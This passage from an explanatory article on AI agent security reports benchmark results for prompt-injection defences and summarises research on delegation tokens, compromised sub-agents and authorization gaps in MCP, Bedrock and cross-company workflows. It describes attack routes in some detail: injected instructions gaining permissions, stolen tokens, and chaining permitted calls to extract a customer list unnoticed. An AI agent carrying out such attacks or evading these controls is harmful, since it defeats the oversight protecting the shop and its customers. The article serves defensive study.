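| Claude Fable 5 | None | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Source marking | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | aiAuthZ | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Source marking | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | aiAuthZ | 0% | 80% | 40% |

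Neither model completed an attack even without a defence, so the gateway had no successful attacks to prevent. It still blocked seven tool calls that served the attacker, including payments and password changes. Clean task success fell from 100% to 80% for both models because the rule refused a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Since that one refusal caused the whole 20-point fall, the score is probably based on about five different tasks, and the true fall could easily be larger or smaller.

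Kodathala credits the list of known payees for the blocked calls, not the signed messages, and says any policy with the same list would have worked equally well. Source marking appeared to make matters worse with Gemini, but this was only two attacks out of 20.

Attacks can also do harm when the attack column shows zero. Without defences, Claude Fable 5 resisted every attack but completed none of the users' tasks while under attack. A customer who wanted only to disrupt the shop's support desk might therefore succeed.

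### A compromised sub-agent

*Agents of Chaos* and the banking tasks mostly involve one agent acting for one person. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examines agents that pass work to sub-agents. Both authors work for VotalAI, and the paper presents the company's agent-security product, LLM Shield, as a commercial version of its ideas. The experiments use a separate, much smaller program, which the company hasn't released.

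One analysis assumes that the attacker completely controls the model's output and examines whether the agent can still exceed the authority it was given. Four threats follow from this assumption: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an injected instruction that obtains extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent with more access than its task needs. The analysis sets out eight requirements for resisting these threats, including narrowing authority at each hop, tying tokens to a particular program, and making every decision outside the model.

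LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular frameworks for building agents, meet none of the eight by default. MCP's authorization rules partly meet some of them, mainly by limiting where a stolen token works and how long it lasts. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, but only inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read MCP's specification. None of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system, so the finding concerns what developers have to add themselves.

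Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools without any authentication. The study also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, and all of them had at least one flaw in how they implemented it.

The researchers' own program is a broker that stands between agents and tools. Each time an agent delegates a task, the broker issues a short-lived token that grants less access than the last and works only for the sub-agent that receives it. In 2,000 random simulated scenarios, a compromised sub-agent with a shared token could perform all 8,100 actions in the environment. With the broker, it could perform an average of 1.5. The exact reduction depends on how small the researchers made each delegated task, so the more useful result is that adding tools to the environment doesn't give the sub-agent more access.

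The broker also accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. As expected from the design, however, an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity could use the victim's stolen token. Workload identity is therefore a shared dependency of the kind that undermines the multiplication, because even perfectly narrow tokens rely on the system that identifies each program for protection against theft. One secret key also protects all the tokens, so anyone who stole it could issue new ones.

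These tests used no live model. They show that the broker confines an agent to its delegated authority, but they don't show whether people would delegate sensibly. If the shop gave a refund sub-agent Ana's full $200 limit and didn't restrict the destination, the broker would allow the $190 refund.

### Requirements that no configuration meets

Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for authorizing agents and rate three configurations against them. The first is a company's MCP server with OAuth, and the second is Amazon Bedrock Agents. In the third, one company's agent passes a job to another company's agent, and the two companies share no login system, policy language or log store.

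| Requirement | MCP with OAuth | Amazon Bedrock Agents | Cross-company workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace each call to a verified chain of principals | Partial | Substantial | None |
| State explicitly what authority someone has delegated | Substantial | Partial | None |
| Narrow authority at every hop | None | None | None |
| Limit what an agent can learn by combining permitted calls | None | None | None |
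| Limit authority in time and allow revocation | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Check each call with a control outside the model | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Keep tamper-resistant records that identify the people responsible | Partial | Substantial | None |

Some of the better ratings are generous, since Amazon's roles don't identify the user and the time limits are based on the clock instead of the task. The researchers based the first two columns on specifications and official documentation, without testing a live system. They found no documented example for the third, so they assembled it as an illustration.

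Combining the two single-company configurations would still leave two rows empty. Surapani and colleagues trace much of the problem to credentials that don't describe the task.

How much each layer matters depends on the deployment. For one agent with fixed tools and no sub-agents, Surapani and colleagues would start with attribution, checks outside the model and audit records. Narrowing authority at each delegation hop can wait until there are more hops. Working prototypes of this narrowing include Muruaga's gateway and Dantuluri and Sundi's broker.

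A limit on combining permitted calls is further from being available. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that provides it, and Dantuluri and Sundi's list includes no equivalent requirement. When every layer lacks the same check, each layer's miss rate for that attack is close to 100%, so multiplying the rates still gives a result close to 100%. A customer list assembled from permitted orders could pass every identity check, content filter and tool-call rule, and the shop would have to discover it afterwards in the audit records.
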